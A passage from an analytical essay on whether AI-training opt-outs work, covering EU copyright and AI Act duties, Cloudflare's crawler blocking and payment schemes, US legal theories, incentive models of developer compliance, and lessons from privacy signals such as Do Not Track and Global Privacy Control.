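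Even a clear ruling for developers might not protect those whose models can reproduce their training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. The court held that the mining exception doesn't cover memorisation. On that view, a rightsholder who never opted out can still win if the model reproduces the work.

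### The Code of Practice and the missing list

Courts decide cases slowly, and before starting a crawl, developers need to know which signals their software should read. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives part of the answer. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also commit to following other suitable machine-readable protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. The measure also encourages companies with search engines to keep a reservation from harming a site's place in search results.

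The first commitment makes some of the legal disputes less important for signatories, because their crawlers have to follow Shoptet's robots.txt rules no matter who wrote them. But the commitment also has the same weakness as robots.txt, since a crawler that the newspaper hasn't named can follow the file and still copy the river article.

The measure covers crawlers that signatories run themselves or have others run for them, but not ready-made datasets. An earlier draft of the Code included a request for signatories to find out about protected content they hadn't crawled, but the final version omits it.

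The Commission held a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 to settle which other protocols count, seeking a list of those that are technically feasible and broadly accepted. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary of the results by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, reports strong disagreement and an evaluation of seven protocols. Bitkom and CEPIC, for example, disagree about marks inside picture files.

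Lawenda notes that the Commission had published no list by October 2026. The two criteria are hard to meet together, because few rightsholders use the more precise formats, so developers have little reason to support them. An official list could break this deadlock, because both groups would know which formats to adopt. It would help small developers most, since they lack the resources to study every proposed format.

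But a developer could read every protocol on the list and still lose in court over a reservation made in another form. The Code says that following it doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law, and Measure 1.3 leaves rightsholders free to reserve their rights in any other appropriate way.

### Which developers the AI Act reaches

The copyright directive applies to anyone who relies on the mining exception, but the AI Act's duty to look for reservations applies only to providers of general-purpose AI. Most of the thousands of AI developers probably don't fall into that group.

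In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission uses computing power as its main test. It generally regards a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations is six times the number of the model's parameters times the number of training tokens. Three examples show how far apart developers can be:

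| Work | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | above the threshold |
| training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, as Fan and colleagues did | 9 × 10^20 | about 110 times too small |
| adapting the 8-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | counts only as a modification |

Someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. In the last example, the limit is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 50,000 times what the team used. A developer who exceeded the limit would have duties only for the modification, including the data added.

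Makers of open-source models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as other providers must. The Act exempts them from some technical documentation if they publish the model under a free licence and don't charge for it. In the Commission's template for the summary, providers list the largest web domains they scraped, generally the top 10 percent by amount of content, so a small regional newspaper may not appear.

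A company based outside the EU is also a provider if it offers a model in the EU, and putting the model on a public download site can be enough to count as offering it. According to a recital, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. The drafters evidently wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker rules. Copyright law is territorial, however, so critics can argue that a recital can't extend the directive to copies made outside the EU.

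Providers don't have to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still binds both companies, but they have to show in some other way that their copyright policies are adequate. They have more freedom in how they do that, but less certainty about what the AI Office will accept.

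Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, order changes and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines don't require providers to retrain these models if that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome, provided that they disclose and justify this. The river article can therefore remain in an old model without breaching the AI Act.

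The rules may also change. By June 2026 the Commission was collecting evidence for an assessment of EU copyright law. In its response, Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, urges the Commission not to narrow the mining exceptions for generative AI. The group argues that mining is used to find patterns in works and produce new knowledge, not to copy their expression for people to enjoy. This argument is more convincing for a study of newspaper vocabulary than for a chatbot whose answer replaces the article. But a narrower exception would harm small developers most, because they can't negotiate thousands of licences.

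### A laboratory, a small team and a dataset maker

Suppose that three developers want the river article and that the newspaper refuses AI training in a TDMRep file but has no AI rules in robots.txt.

The first is a large American laboratory that has signed the Code and sells its model in the EU. Its crawler follows robots.txt, finds no refusal and copies the article. The laboratory can argue that Measure 1.3 doesn't yet require it to read the TDMRep file, because TDMRep is neither an official standard nor widely used. That argument fails if the Commission puts TDMRep on its list. The newspaper's reservation may be valid under the directive in either case, but suing over copies made in America would be difficult. The AI Office is a greater risk to the laboratory. If the laboratory has a turnover of €50 billion and its policy for finding reservations is inadequate, the Office could fine it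 up to €1.5 billion.

The second developer is a team of three in Bratislava. They download an open 8-billion-parameter model and adapt it with 100 million tokens of news, roughly 100,000 articles, to build an assistant for local history. The AI Act doesn't treat them as providers, so they don't need a copyright policy or have to publish a summary of their data. But they copy the articles in Slovakia, so they need the mining exception for each one. They therefore have to respect the newspaper's TDMRep file. They may also have to respect plain-language notices on other sites, because Slovak law doesn't prescribe a form for opt-outs. The newspaper is unlikely to find out if they ignore its opt-out. They have no duty to check what the original developer trained on.

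The third is a non-profit association that compiles a dataset of pictures and captions for others to train on, including the photograph that accompanies the river article. It places no model on the market, so Article 53 doesn't apply to it. If it qualifies as a research organisation, it may copy the photograph for its research despite the newspaper's reservation. The research exception doesn't cover publication, so the association has good reason to publish only the pictures' web addresses and captions, as LAION did.

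A company that later downloads the picture to train a commercial model makes its own copy, which the association's research exception doesn't cover. The company therefore has to rely on Article 4 and look for a reservation of rights. If the dataset leaves out the address of the page where each picture appeared, as CommonPool does, the company may have no way to find the newspaper's TDMRep file.

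## Blocking, identifying and charging crawlers

The newspaper's TDMRep file has no effect on a developer who never looks for it. A barrier works even on that developer, because it controls whether the crawler receives the page. Many sites rent a barrier from a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose machines receive every request to a website first. The network can therefore block a crawler's requests before they reach the newspaper's own server.

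### One request, step by step

Suppose the newspaper has licensed its articles to OpenAI and refuses other AI crawlers. A visitor that calls itself GPTBot requests the river article, and the network looks up that name in the newspaper's settings. If the newspaper refused GPTBot, the network could block the request without checking whether the visitor was genuine. But the newspaper admits GPTBot, so other scrapers have a reason to use its name.

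Checking a visitor's network address exposes only some impostors, because many operators don't publish their crawlers' addresses and several customers of a cloud company may share the same address.

With a newer method, Web Bot Auth, which the IETF is working to standardise, the crawler signs each request. If OpenAI signed GPTBot's requests this way, one might look like this in simplified form:

```
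GET /news/river
User-Agent: GPTBot
Signature-Agent: ADDRESS-OF-PUBLIC-KEYS
Signature-Input: site name, time signed, expiry time, key used
Signature: k7Qm2x...
```

OpenAI would keep a private key and publish the matching public key. Its crawler would sign its requests with the private key, and the network would check the signatures with the public one. An impostor can copy GPTBot's name but can't compute a valid signature. A signature copied from a genuine request fails at other sites and soon expires.

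The signature shows who sent the request, but not what the sender will do with the page. Anyone can create a key in minutes, so the network operator also has to decide whom to trust. Cloudflare gives a "Verified" label to bots whose operators identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, this label stopped guaranteeing entry in July 2026, and a verified bot now gets in only if the site's owner allows its category, such as search or training. Unverified bots are still blocked by default.

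The newspaper's network might then respond as follows:

| What the network finds | What it sends |
|---|---|
| GPTBot's name with a valid signature | the article |
| GPTBot's name without a valid signature | a refusal |
| a known AI crawler without a licence | a refusal, or a price |
| an unknown bot | a refusal |
| what looks like a reader's browser | the article |

### Cloudflare's changing defaults

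More than 20 percent of web domains use Cloudflare, so its initial settings matter more than any one publisher's policy. Until July 2025 AI crawlers could enter a customer's site if the owner did nothing, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Tobitt (2025), in *UK and US publishers back move to block AI scrapers by default*, reported the first change, which more than a dozen large publishers supported. Cloudflare has since announced two more:

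| Announced | What a new domain starts with |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI crawlers can't enter without permission or payment |
| July 2026 | training crawlers and agents can't fetch pages with ads, but search crawlers can |
| August 2026 | sites that live on advertising ask crawlers not to train, and other sites start with no restrictions |

The July 2026 default was due to take effect on 15 September. The August announcement seems to have replaced it for new domains, although PPC Land still listed the September blocking date after that announcement.

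Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot collect pages for both search and training. Under the July plan, a site that blocked training would therefore have blocked all three and disappeared from search. In August, Montti (2026) relayed an anecdotal claim that this was already happening in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*.

Cloudflare then set four conditions for such a crawler to keep its access to sites that refuse training. The crawler must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt. Its operator must let owners opt out of AI summaries, show them which pages it made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. On 15 September Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" label and a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow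 AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Bing's support for them in robots.txt was still pending.

The largest search companies therefore receive a request, and Cloudflare blocks crawlers that mix search and training without meeting its conditions. This is stronger than robots.txt alone, because a company that ignores the request risks losing access to every Cloudflare site that refuses training. But the newspaper still can't check whether Google trains on a page it collected for search.

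Cloudflare is also replacing its managed robots.txt with a feature that writes the file from the same settings that control its blocks. The feature is on by default for new customers. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that the feature's three settings can't express a policy for a single crawler. A newspaper that licenses its articles only to OpenAI would have to switch the feature off and edit the file by hand.

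### Admitting only approved crawlers

Reuters and Time switched in 2026 to refusing every bot they haven't approved, Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports. Time's allowlist has about 70 bots, some of which keep its own website running. Reuters considers whether a bot brings licence fees, readers or advertising income, or is needed for the site to function. When the magazine publisher People Inc. made the same change, the number of crawler names it refused rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000, compared with the 63 names that IPTC tracks.

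An allowlist solves the DeepSeekBot problem because it keeps out crawlers the newspaper has never heard of until their developers ask for access. Developers then have to find the newspapers, instead of newspapers having to find the developers. The team of three in Bratislava, who want news articles for a local-history assistant, would need 500 hours to write to 2,000 newspapers at 15 minutes each. That is about three months of one person's time before any newspaper had agreed. The newspaper has less to do only if few developers ask. If 5,000 asked and each request took five minutes to assess, the newspaper would spend more than 400 hours on them.

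Reuters publishes its allowlist in robots.txt, so the list is still only a request to crawlers, and one of the company's managers calls it "non-binding". Reuters values it as an invitation to negotiate and as a public benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping. The company says that its traffic hasn't fallen and that the savings from serving fewer bots can almost cover the cost of the blocking service. Reuters had two years of data on which bots it could refuse without losing revenue, and a small newspaper probably lacks such data.

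### Charging for each page

Cloudflare began a private test of its pay per crawl system in July 2025. The system is built around 402, a little-used status code in HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, that means "payment required". A crawler that requests the river article without offering to pay receives a 402 reply with the price. If it repeats the request with an offer to pay, it receives the article. The publisher sets a flat fee per request and chooses which crawlers get free access, which must pay and which are blocked. Cloudflare handles the payments. AI companies must first register with Cloudflare and sign their requests, according to TelecomTalk's *Cloudflare Launches Pay Per Crawl to Help Publishers Monetise AI Access*.

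A posted price would help the Bratislava team, which could buy 100,000 articles at one cent each for $1,000 without negotiating with anyone. The same price would ruin a non-profit like Common Crawl, which would have had to pay $21.7 million for the 2.17 billion pages in its September 2026 archive.

In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning pay per crawl into Pay Per Use. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that crawling is a poor measure of value, because a company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. More than half of the requests from well-behaved crawlers are for pages that haven't changed. Under Pay Per Use, the answer engine Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results.

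Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which announced the beta version in September, says that AI companies report their own use of publishers' content. Cloudflare can count a crawler's visits itself, but it can't see every answer a company generates, so publishers have to trust the company's figures. This brings back some of the weakness of opt-out requests, which rely on AI companies to comply voluntarily.

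Cloudflare is also testing a more general gateway. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes how owners could charge any visitor's software for a page or dataset. Payment would be in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The Defiant reports that Amazon's content delivery network has let publishers charge AI agents per request since June 2026.

### What barriers miss and whom they stop

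A scraper that passes for a reader's browser gets the article even if the newspaper has refused AI use. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. told an industry event that blocking is still worthwhile because it adds "friction". She said it slows most scrapers by two seconds and forces some to pay to route their requests through household internet connections. These obstacles may stop a scraper with thin margins, but a company that resells the same articles to many AI developers can spread the cost.

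Small developers are easier to block when they identify their crawlers honestly. If the Bratislava team gives its crawler a truthful name, an allowlist refuses it, but the same program might get through by posing as a browser. Lee and Becker see a similar incentive in search, where established companies use one crawler for both search and training, and newcomers have reason to be evasive to catch up. Small developers also often run their software on someone else's platform. Cloudflare is testing a line in the request that names the platform's customer, so that a site could admit one developer without admitting everyone who uses the same platform.

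Barriers also block visitors that site owners didn't mean to refuse. When People Inc. switched to an allowlist, its email distribution broke for about five minutes because the company had forgotten that the mailing systems check links before sending. An allowlist also blocks an archive's crawler unless the site owner remembers to add it, and the archive may not have the staff to write to thousands of sites. European law doesn't let a newspaper opt out of research mining by a university, but a firewall can still block the university's crawler. Lee and Becker concede that a system of trusted identities may not work for people who can't risk being identified, and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

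A developer can register once with a network such as Cloudflare instead of approaching millions of sites, and losing that registration is what Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". But one company then defines the categories, judges who is honest, sells the blocking and handles the payments. A wrong decision could shut a small developer out of a large part of the web at once. Google was big enough to be offered conditions, but the Bratislava team has no comparable bargaining power.

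### What US law adds

In the United States, a barrier may also improve the newspaper's legal position. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if visitors can get past it only by applying some information, process or treatment with the copyright owner's authority. Stein (2025) held in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that Ziff Davis's robots.txt files did not meet this definition. The judge added that circumvention requires an act that disables or voids the measure, such as decrypting a work, so ignoring a robots.txt file does not qualify.

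Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, because they would have made no difference, according to MLex's *Ziff Davis denied another chance in US copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). Other plaintiffs had argued the same theory, and Stein's decision doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

A footnote in the first ruling describes a case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), in which robots.txt did count as a technological measure. It counted because software enforced the website owner's request, which prevented people from viewing old copies of the site in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

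By this reasoning, a login or payment gate fits section 1201 better than robots.txt does, because visitors have to supply a password or payment. A block on GPTBot's name is harder to classify, because any browser can still open the page without a password. A scraper could argue that nothing controls access to the page. The newspaper could answer that posing as a browser bypasses the block, and the statute's definition of circumvention does include bypassing.

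Stein's rulings on robots.txt concern only section 1201, as *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* stresses on Eric Goldman's blog. They therefore leave questions of contract law open. Most websites put their terms behind a link at the bottom of the page, and courts are reluctant to enforce such terms because visitors may never have seen them. Atkinson argues that a company whose bot copies the page containing the terms has actual notice of them. He would exempt non-profits that mainly do scientific research.

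Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, go further and argue that robots.txt can itself form a contract. The owner offers access on certain conditions, and a developer accepts by sending a crawler that reads the file and then takes the pages. A contract also requires the owner to get something in return, and Chang and He suggest traffic and visibility. That is plausible for a search engine but much less so for a training crawler. Their theory is also harder to apply to small developers whose crawlers never open robots.txt, because these developers could say they never saw the offer.

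A barrier helps with this problem, because people who create an account usually have to accept its terms, and a crawler's operator can see from a 402 reply that access has a price. Copyright law may still override the contract. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's separate claim of unjust enrichment because it was equivalent to a copyright claim. A contract claim also involves a promise, but American courts disagree about whether that is enough to keep copyright law from overriding it.

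The newspaper could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case a server. The claim suits a site that crawlers have slowed down or crashed. It is less useful against a crawler that copies the river article without noticeably burdening the server, and Chang and He propose a negligence claim for such cases.

Even a barrier may not be enough if the pages behind it are otherwise public. When LinkedIn tried to block hiQ Labs, a company that scraped its members' public profiles, hiQ sued to stop the blocking. In 2022 a federal appeals court sided with hiQ on the main US computer-fraud law, though it noted that scraped sites might still sue over contract, copyright or trespass. A newspaper therefore gets the strongest legal protection by putting its articles behind a login, but it loses casual readers. Ziff Davis, which earns much of its money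 from advertising and sales commissions, doesn't usually use paywalls.

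## Why thousands of developers may not follow one signal

Few newspapers can afford to put everything behind a login, so most of their articles are protected only if developers choose to obey opt-outs. Publishers can pressure a handful of large companies one at a time, but they can't do that with thousands of developers. Whether opt-outs work therefore depends on what each developer gains by obeying them and how much damage a few developers can do by ignoring them.

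### How many developers there are

Nobody keeps a register of AI developers. The best available counts each cover a different layer:

| Developers who | Best available count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| run their own crawlers | 63 crawler names on IPTC's list | crawlers that nobody has noticed or that pose as browsers |
| train general-purpose models | 21 signatories of the EU's Code of Practice | every provider that hasn't signed |
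| adapt existing models | 2.96 million public model repositories on Hugging Face | private models |
| only run assistants or agents | none | everyone |

The first count is of names, and one company can have several, so there are probably a few dozen declared operators. The second count comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose list may not yet include the newest signatories. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories when the Code opened. The Commission's list does not include Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers.

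The Hugging Face figure is for August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A repository is a public folder that holds a model, and one developer can publish many. Alibaba alone has released more than 460 open models, Fortune (2026) reports. Many repositories hold models that were not trained further. For example, 28,531 of those based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, are conversions into a format that runs on ordinary computers.

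Even a cautious estimate puts the number of publishers in the thousands. About 14 percent of the repositories, or 426,000, have at least 200 lifetime downloads. If each publisher had 100 of these, which is surely too many, there would be about 4,300 publishers. At the other extreme, Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), most of whom probably only download. The number who train on web text lies somewhere in between. These figures exclude developers who build assistants on a paid service such as OpenAI's.

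### Agreeing on a signal and obeying it

Developers may not agree on which opt-out format to read, or they may read the signal and use the content anyway.

Choosing a format is a coordination game, in which each party does best by making the same choice as the others. A newspaper wants to publish its refusal in the format that developers read, and a developer who intends to comply wants to read one format instead of thirteen. Once most parties use one format, nobody gains by switching, so a few large players can set the standard by adopting a format first. OpenAI did this when it let websites refuse GPTBot through robots.txt, and a year later it described the approach as "widely embraced by leading AI developers" (OpenAI, 2024). The four companies behind the shared training token are attempting the same thing.

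Some developers may prefer that no standard exists, because as long as formats compete, a developer can ignore all of them and blame the confusion. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) examines signals that tell advertising companies whether they may track a person. It describes adoption as a coordination problem, but also observes that the companies welcome signals that grant permission and would rather not receive refusals.

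Obeying is a different kind of problem. Suppose two developers can each gain 3 points by training on refused articles. Each time one of them does so, publishers respond by closing more of their pages, which costs both developers 2 points. The first developer's result is then:

| | The other obeys | The other ignores refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | −2 |
| Ignore refusals | 1 | −1 |

Each developer is one point better off ignoring refusals, whatever the other does, so both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a common format doesn't change the payoffs. The incentive to ignore refusals is stronger with a thousand developers, because one small team's behaviour hardly affects what publishers do, so the team keeps almost the whole gain.

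The dilemma exists only if developers gain from training on the refused text. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, small models trained without it did equally well on general tests, so many developers may have little to gain by ignoring refusals. Medical text was an exception.

### When obeying pays

A developer who cares only about costs and benefits will obey if:

```
value of refused data + cost of filtering
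    ≤ chance of detection × sanction + expected loss of reputation
```

A developer deciding whether to ignore refusals weighs what it would save or gain against what it would risk. Filtering can take little extra work for a company that already runs a crawler. Abu-Fadel cites data on more than 50 publisher properties from ScalePost, a firm that measures visibility in AI answers. Over 30 days, the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to these properties, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt.

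The following example uses invented but plausible values for three developers. The last row shows how likely detection must be before obeying pays, leaving reputation aside:

| | Large listed company | Anonymous team of three | Company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of refused data | €20 million | €80 | €5 million |
| Cost of filtering | €2 million | €300 | €500,000 |
| Sanction | €1.5 billion | €10,000 | €15 million |
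| Chance of detection needed | 1.5% | 3.8% | 37% |

The large company has an annual turnover of €50 billion, and its sanction is the highest fine that the AI Act sets for general-purpose AI providers. Regulators, journalists and opposing lawyers watch such a company, so a 1.5 percent chance of detection seems realistic. It could also lose investors and licensing partners. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine of €50 million, the chance would have to be 44 percent, and its reputation would matter much more.

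The team of three publishes a model under a pseudonym. It wants 100,000 news articles, which it values at one cent each, and 8,000 of them are refused. If one such team in a thousand gets caught, the expected penalty is €10. Ignoring the refusals saves the team €380, of which €80 is the value of the refused articles and €300 is the day's work needed to write a filter. This fits the test in which 20 of 23 small developers' crawlers never opened robots.txt. If the team's download tool removed refused articles automatically, ignoring refusals would gain the team only €80, and some teams wouldn't bother to switch the filter off.

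The company abroad has a turnover of €200 million and sells its model in the EU, so it faces a maximum fine of €15 million. A 37 percent chance of detection seems high when the company trains its model privately in another country. If it leaves the European market, the expected fine falls to almost nothing. Its reputation at home then matters only if people there care whether it respects foreign newspapers' opt-outs.

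### A thousand developers or five collectors

Even if each developer is very likely to obey the signal, a large group will probably include some who don't. Suppose that 1,000 developers each obey with probability 0.99, independently of one another. On average, ten will ignore the signal, and the chance that all 1,000 obey is 0.99 to the 1,000th power, or about one in 23,000. If the developers all get their web text from five collectors, and only the collectors have to obey, each with the same probability, the chance that all five do is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 0.95.

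| Each obeys with probability | Expected number out of 1,000 who ignore it | Chance that none of 1,000 does | Chance that none of five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | practically zero | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.00004 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.995 |

For the newspaper to have a 95 percent chance that all 1,000 developers obey its refusal, each would have to obey with probability 0.99995. No measured group of crawlers has been shown to comply at close to that rate.

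Having five collectors doesn't improve the average outcome. If each collector supplies 200 developers and fails with probability 0.01, the expected number of developers who receive refused text is still ten. Usually none do, but occasionally a single failure reaches 200 at once. The advantage of having few collectors is that publishers and regulators can watch five organisations closely enough to make them more reliable, which they can't do with a thousand.

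Developers aren't independent either. They copy each other's code, download the same datasets and follow the same news. If all 1,000 used the same filtering tool, and it worked with probability 0.99, there would be a 99 percent chance that they all obeyed the refusal and a 1 percent chance that they all ignored it. Shared habits can make complete obedience much more likely than in the first calculation, but they can also make a failure much larger.

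### Counting users instead of developers

The chance that every developer obeys a refusal is a very strict measure of success. A newspaper that fears losing readers to AI assistants cares mainly about the assistants that people use. Suppose that five companies serve 90 percent of users and all obey, while 995 others share the remaining 10 percent and half of them obey. If the small developers that obey are as popular as those that don't, 95 percent of users are with a developer that obeys, even though only about half of all developers do. Agreement among a few large companies may therefore give this newspaper most of what it wants, even if about 500 small developers do not obey.

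Use of open models is also uneven. The AI Wire reports that 1.5 percent of repositories on Hugging Face, about 44,000, account for 99.2 percent of downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of users, though, because software often downloads the same model repeatedly. One small model for comparing texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. The figures also leave out services such as ChatGPT, which people use without downloading a model.

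Popular models also tend to be old. Of the 25 most downloaded repositories, 13 date from 2022, the year before OpenAI announced GPTBot. Even if every developer began obeying opt-outs tomorrow, the newspaper's refusal would not affect those models, because they have already been trained.

Weighting developers by users can also hide the ones who matter most. Common Crawl would count for almost nothing because it has no chatbot, although many developers train on its archive. A better weight for collectors is the number of models that depend on them. A hobbyist who adapts an image model to imitate one photographer's style would also count for little, but even with fewer than 200 downloads, the model can harm the photographer if a few of the photographer's clients use it.

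### What happened to three privacy signals

The closest precedents are signals that people send to websites and advertising companies about their personal data. Browser makers and privacy advocates have tried three main ones since the 1990s:

| Signal | Who had to honour it | Legal backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), 2002 | websites, by describing their data practices truthfully | none | about 20,000 websites used it by 2010, but it is now obsolete |
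| Do Not Track, 2009 | websites and advertising companies | none | major browsers offered it, but only nine companies publicly supported it |
| Global Privacy Control (GPC), 2020 | larger businesses that sell or share personal data | binding in California since 2021, and later in other states | roughly half of the websites measured record the opt-out |

With P3P, a website described its data practices in a file, and the visitor's browser compared them with the visitor's preferences. Hils and colleagues report that a Microsoft support page described a faulty configuration that got past this check, and that researchers later found the same configuration, with the same typing error, on 2,756 websites. Websites that misdescribed their practices faced no consequences.

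Do Not Track was much simpler, just one line, "DNT: 1", that the browser added to each request. In 2012 Microsoft decided to switch it on by default in Internet Explorer, and advertisers objected that the signal no longer expressed the user's own choice. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's trade body, withdrew from the group writing the standard. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, write that the Do Not Track standard also left companies to define "tracking" for themselves, and that the industry cited the lack of consensus and of any legal duty as reasons to ignore it. AI developers could similarly object that Shoptet's opt-outs are set by default and that the definitions of AI use are unfinished.

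GPC works in almost the same way, with the line "Sec-GPC: 1", but it refers to a right in California's privacy law to stop businesses from selling or sharing personal data. In February 2021, a few weeks after California's attorney general publicly backed the signal, Hils and colleagues found it on only six of the 100,000 most popular websites. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, says a 2022 settlement between California and the retailer Sephora established that ignoring GPC breaks the law.

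Compliance then became common but far from universal. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined websites that appeared to sell or share data and kept a readable record of visitors' choices. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 43 to 45 percent of them fully recorded a GPC opt-out. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports rates of 46.6 and 47.2 percent in August 2025 for the two formats that the advertising industry uses to pass such choices on.

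A website that records the opt-out may not pass it on to its advertising partners. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7 percent of advertisers never received a record in either format. Many websites also load tracking pixels, which are invisible images that notify another company of a visit. After a GPC opt-out or one of two other kinds, 57 to 64 percent of websites loaded fewer of these pixels, but only 5 to 7 percent stopped loading them altogether. Some of the companies may have contracts that legally allow them to keep receiving data, and outsiders can't see those contracts.

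An audit by the privacy firm webXray found that Google continued to track visitors in 86 percent of cases despite the signal, Meta in 69 percent and Microsoft in 50 percent (CalMatters, 2026). Google said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies are necessary for operations.

### How much of the difference is due to law

Do Not Track and GPC are technically similar, and the main difference is that a business can be fined for ignoring GPC. Legal backing therefore probably explains most of the gap between the nine companies that supported Do Not Track and the nearly half of measured websites that support GPC. Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *Conflicting Privacy Preference Signals in the Wild*, likewise argue that such signals become important when they refer to an enforceable legal basis. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in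 *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, blame the failure of both P3P and Do Not Track on the lack of enforcement. Zimmeck, who co-wrote that paper, also helped write the GPC specification and so has a stake in this explanation. P3P had other problems, since it was complicated and few browsers supported it properly.

Law can't be the whole explanation, because compliance stayed near one half even after GPC became binding. Penalties may be too small. Polaris, a vehicle maker, settled for $910,986 in November 2026, partly because it had ignored browser signals (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). Hertz has to pay $1.55 million under the same law (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). A company that gained $2 million by breaking the law would still come out ahead after either payment, even if it were certain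 to be caught.

Companies also adopt signals that benefit them. After the EU adopted its data protection law, the advertising industry designed a signal, the Transparency and Consent Framework, which records that a visitor has agreed to tracking. By February 2021, 684 advertising companies had registered to receive it. The law gave them a reason to want proof of permission. An AI licence is attractive to a developer because it also provides that proof, while an opt-out only reduces the material the developer can use.

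California is now dealing with some of the disputes that weakened Do Not Track. On 4 December, the state's privacy regulator opened a public consultation on new rules for opt-out signals (CalPrivacy, 2026). Under the *Proposed Text of Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026), a signal would count if it used a commonly recognised format and the software sending it made its purpose clear. If the signal conflicted with a permission the person had given a particular business, the business would have to follow the signal, though it could tell the person about the conflict. Google plans to do the reverse by letting an explicit rule for Google-Extended override the shared training token. From January 2027, browsers must also offer users a way to send an opt-out signal, which leaves compliance by businesses as the main obstacle.

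GPC is an optimistic precedent for AI opt-outs for two reasons. Researchers can see whether a web page loads trackers after an opt-out, but they can't observe a developer training a model. California's law also covers only businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians or make half their revenue from selling such data. GPC's record therefore comes mostly from companies with a business at risk, and is little evidence of how an anonymous team of three would respond to an opt-out.

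### Where a few firms could act for the rest

In the pessimistic case, the number of developers grows faster than anyone can check them. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen-based repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of roughly 70,000 a year. Most of these developers are too small for the AI Act's main duties, and nobody is likely to detect what they trained on. If a binding signal aimed at large businesses reaches only half of them, a voluntary one aimed at all developers should reach a smaller share.

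The optimistic case is that most small developers build on models from a few large suppliers, so it matters less whether they follow the signal themselves. Hugging Face counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, counts more than 300,000 derivatives, perhaps because it includes models hosted elsewhere. If Alibaba left opted-out text out of the next Qwen's training data, everyone who adapted that model would inherit the exclusion without doing anything.

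But models derived from Qwen, Google and Meta together make up only about a tenth of the repositories on Hugging Face, although others may use the same base models without declaring it. Having few suppliers also helps the newspaper only if they obey its opt-out, and the most popular one hasn't signed the Code of Practice.

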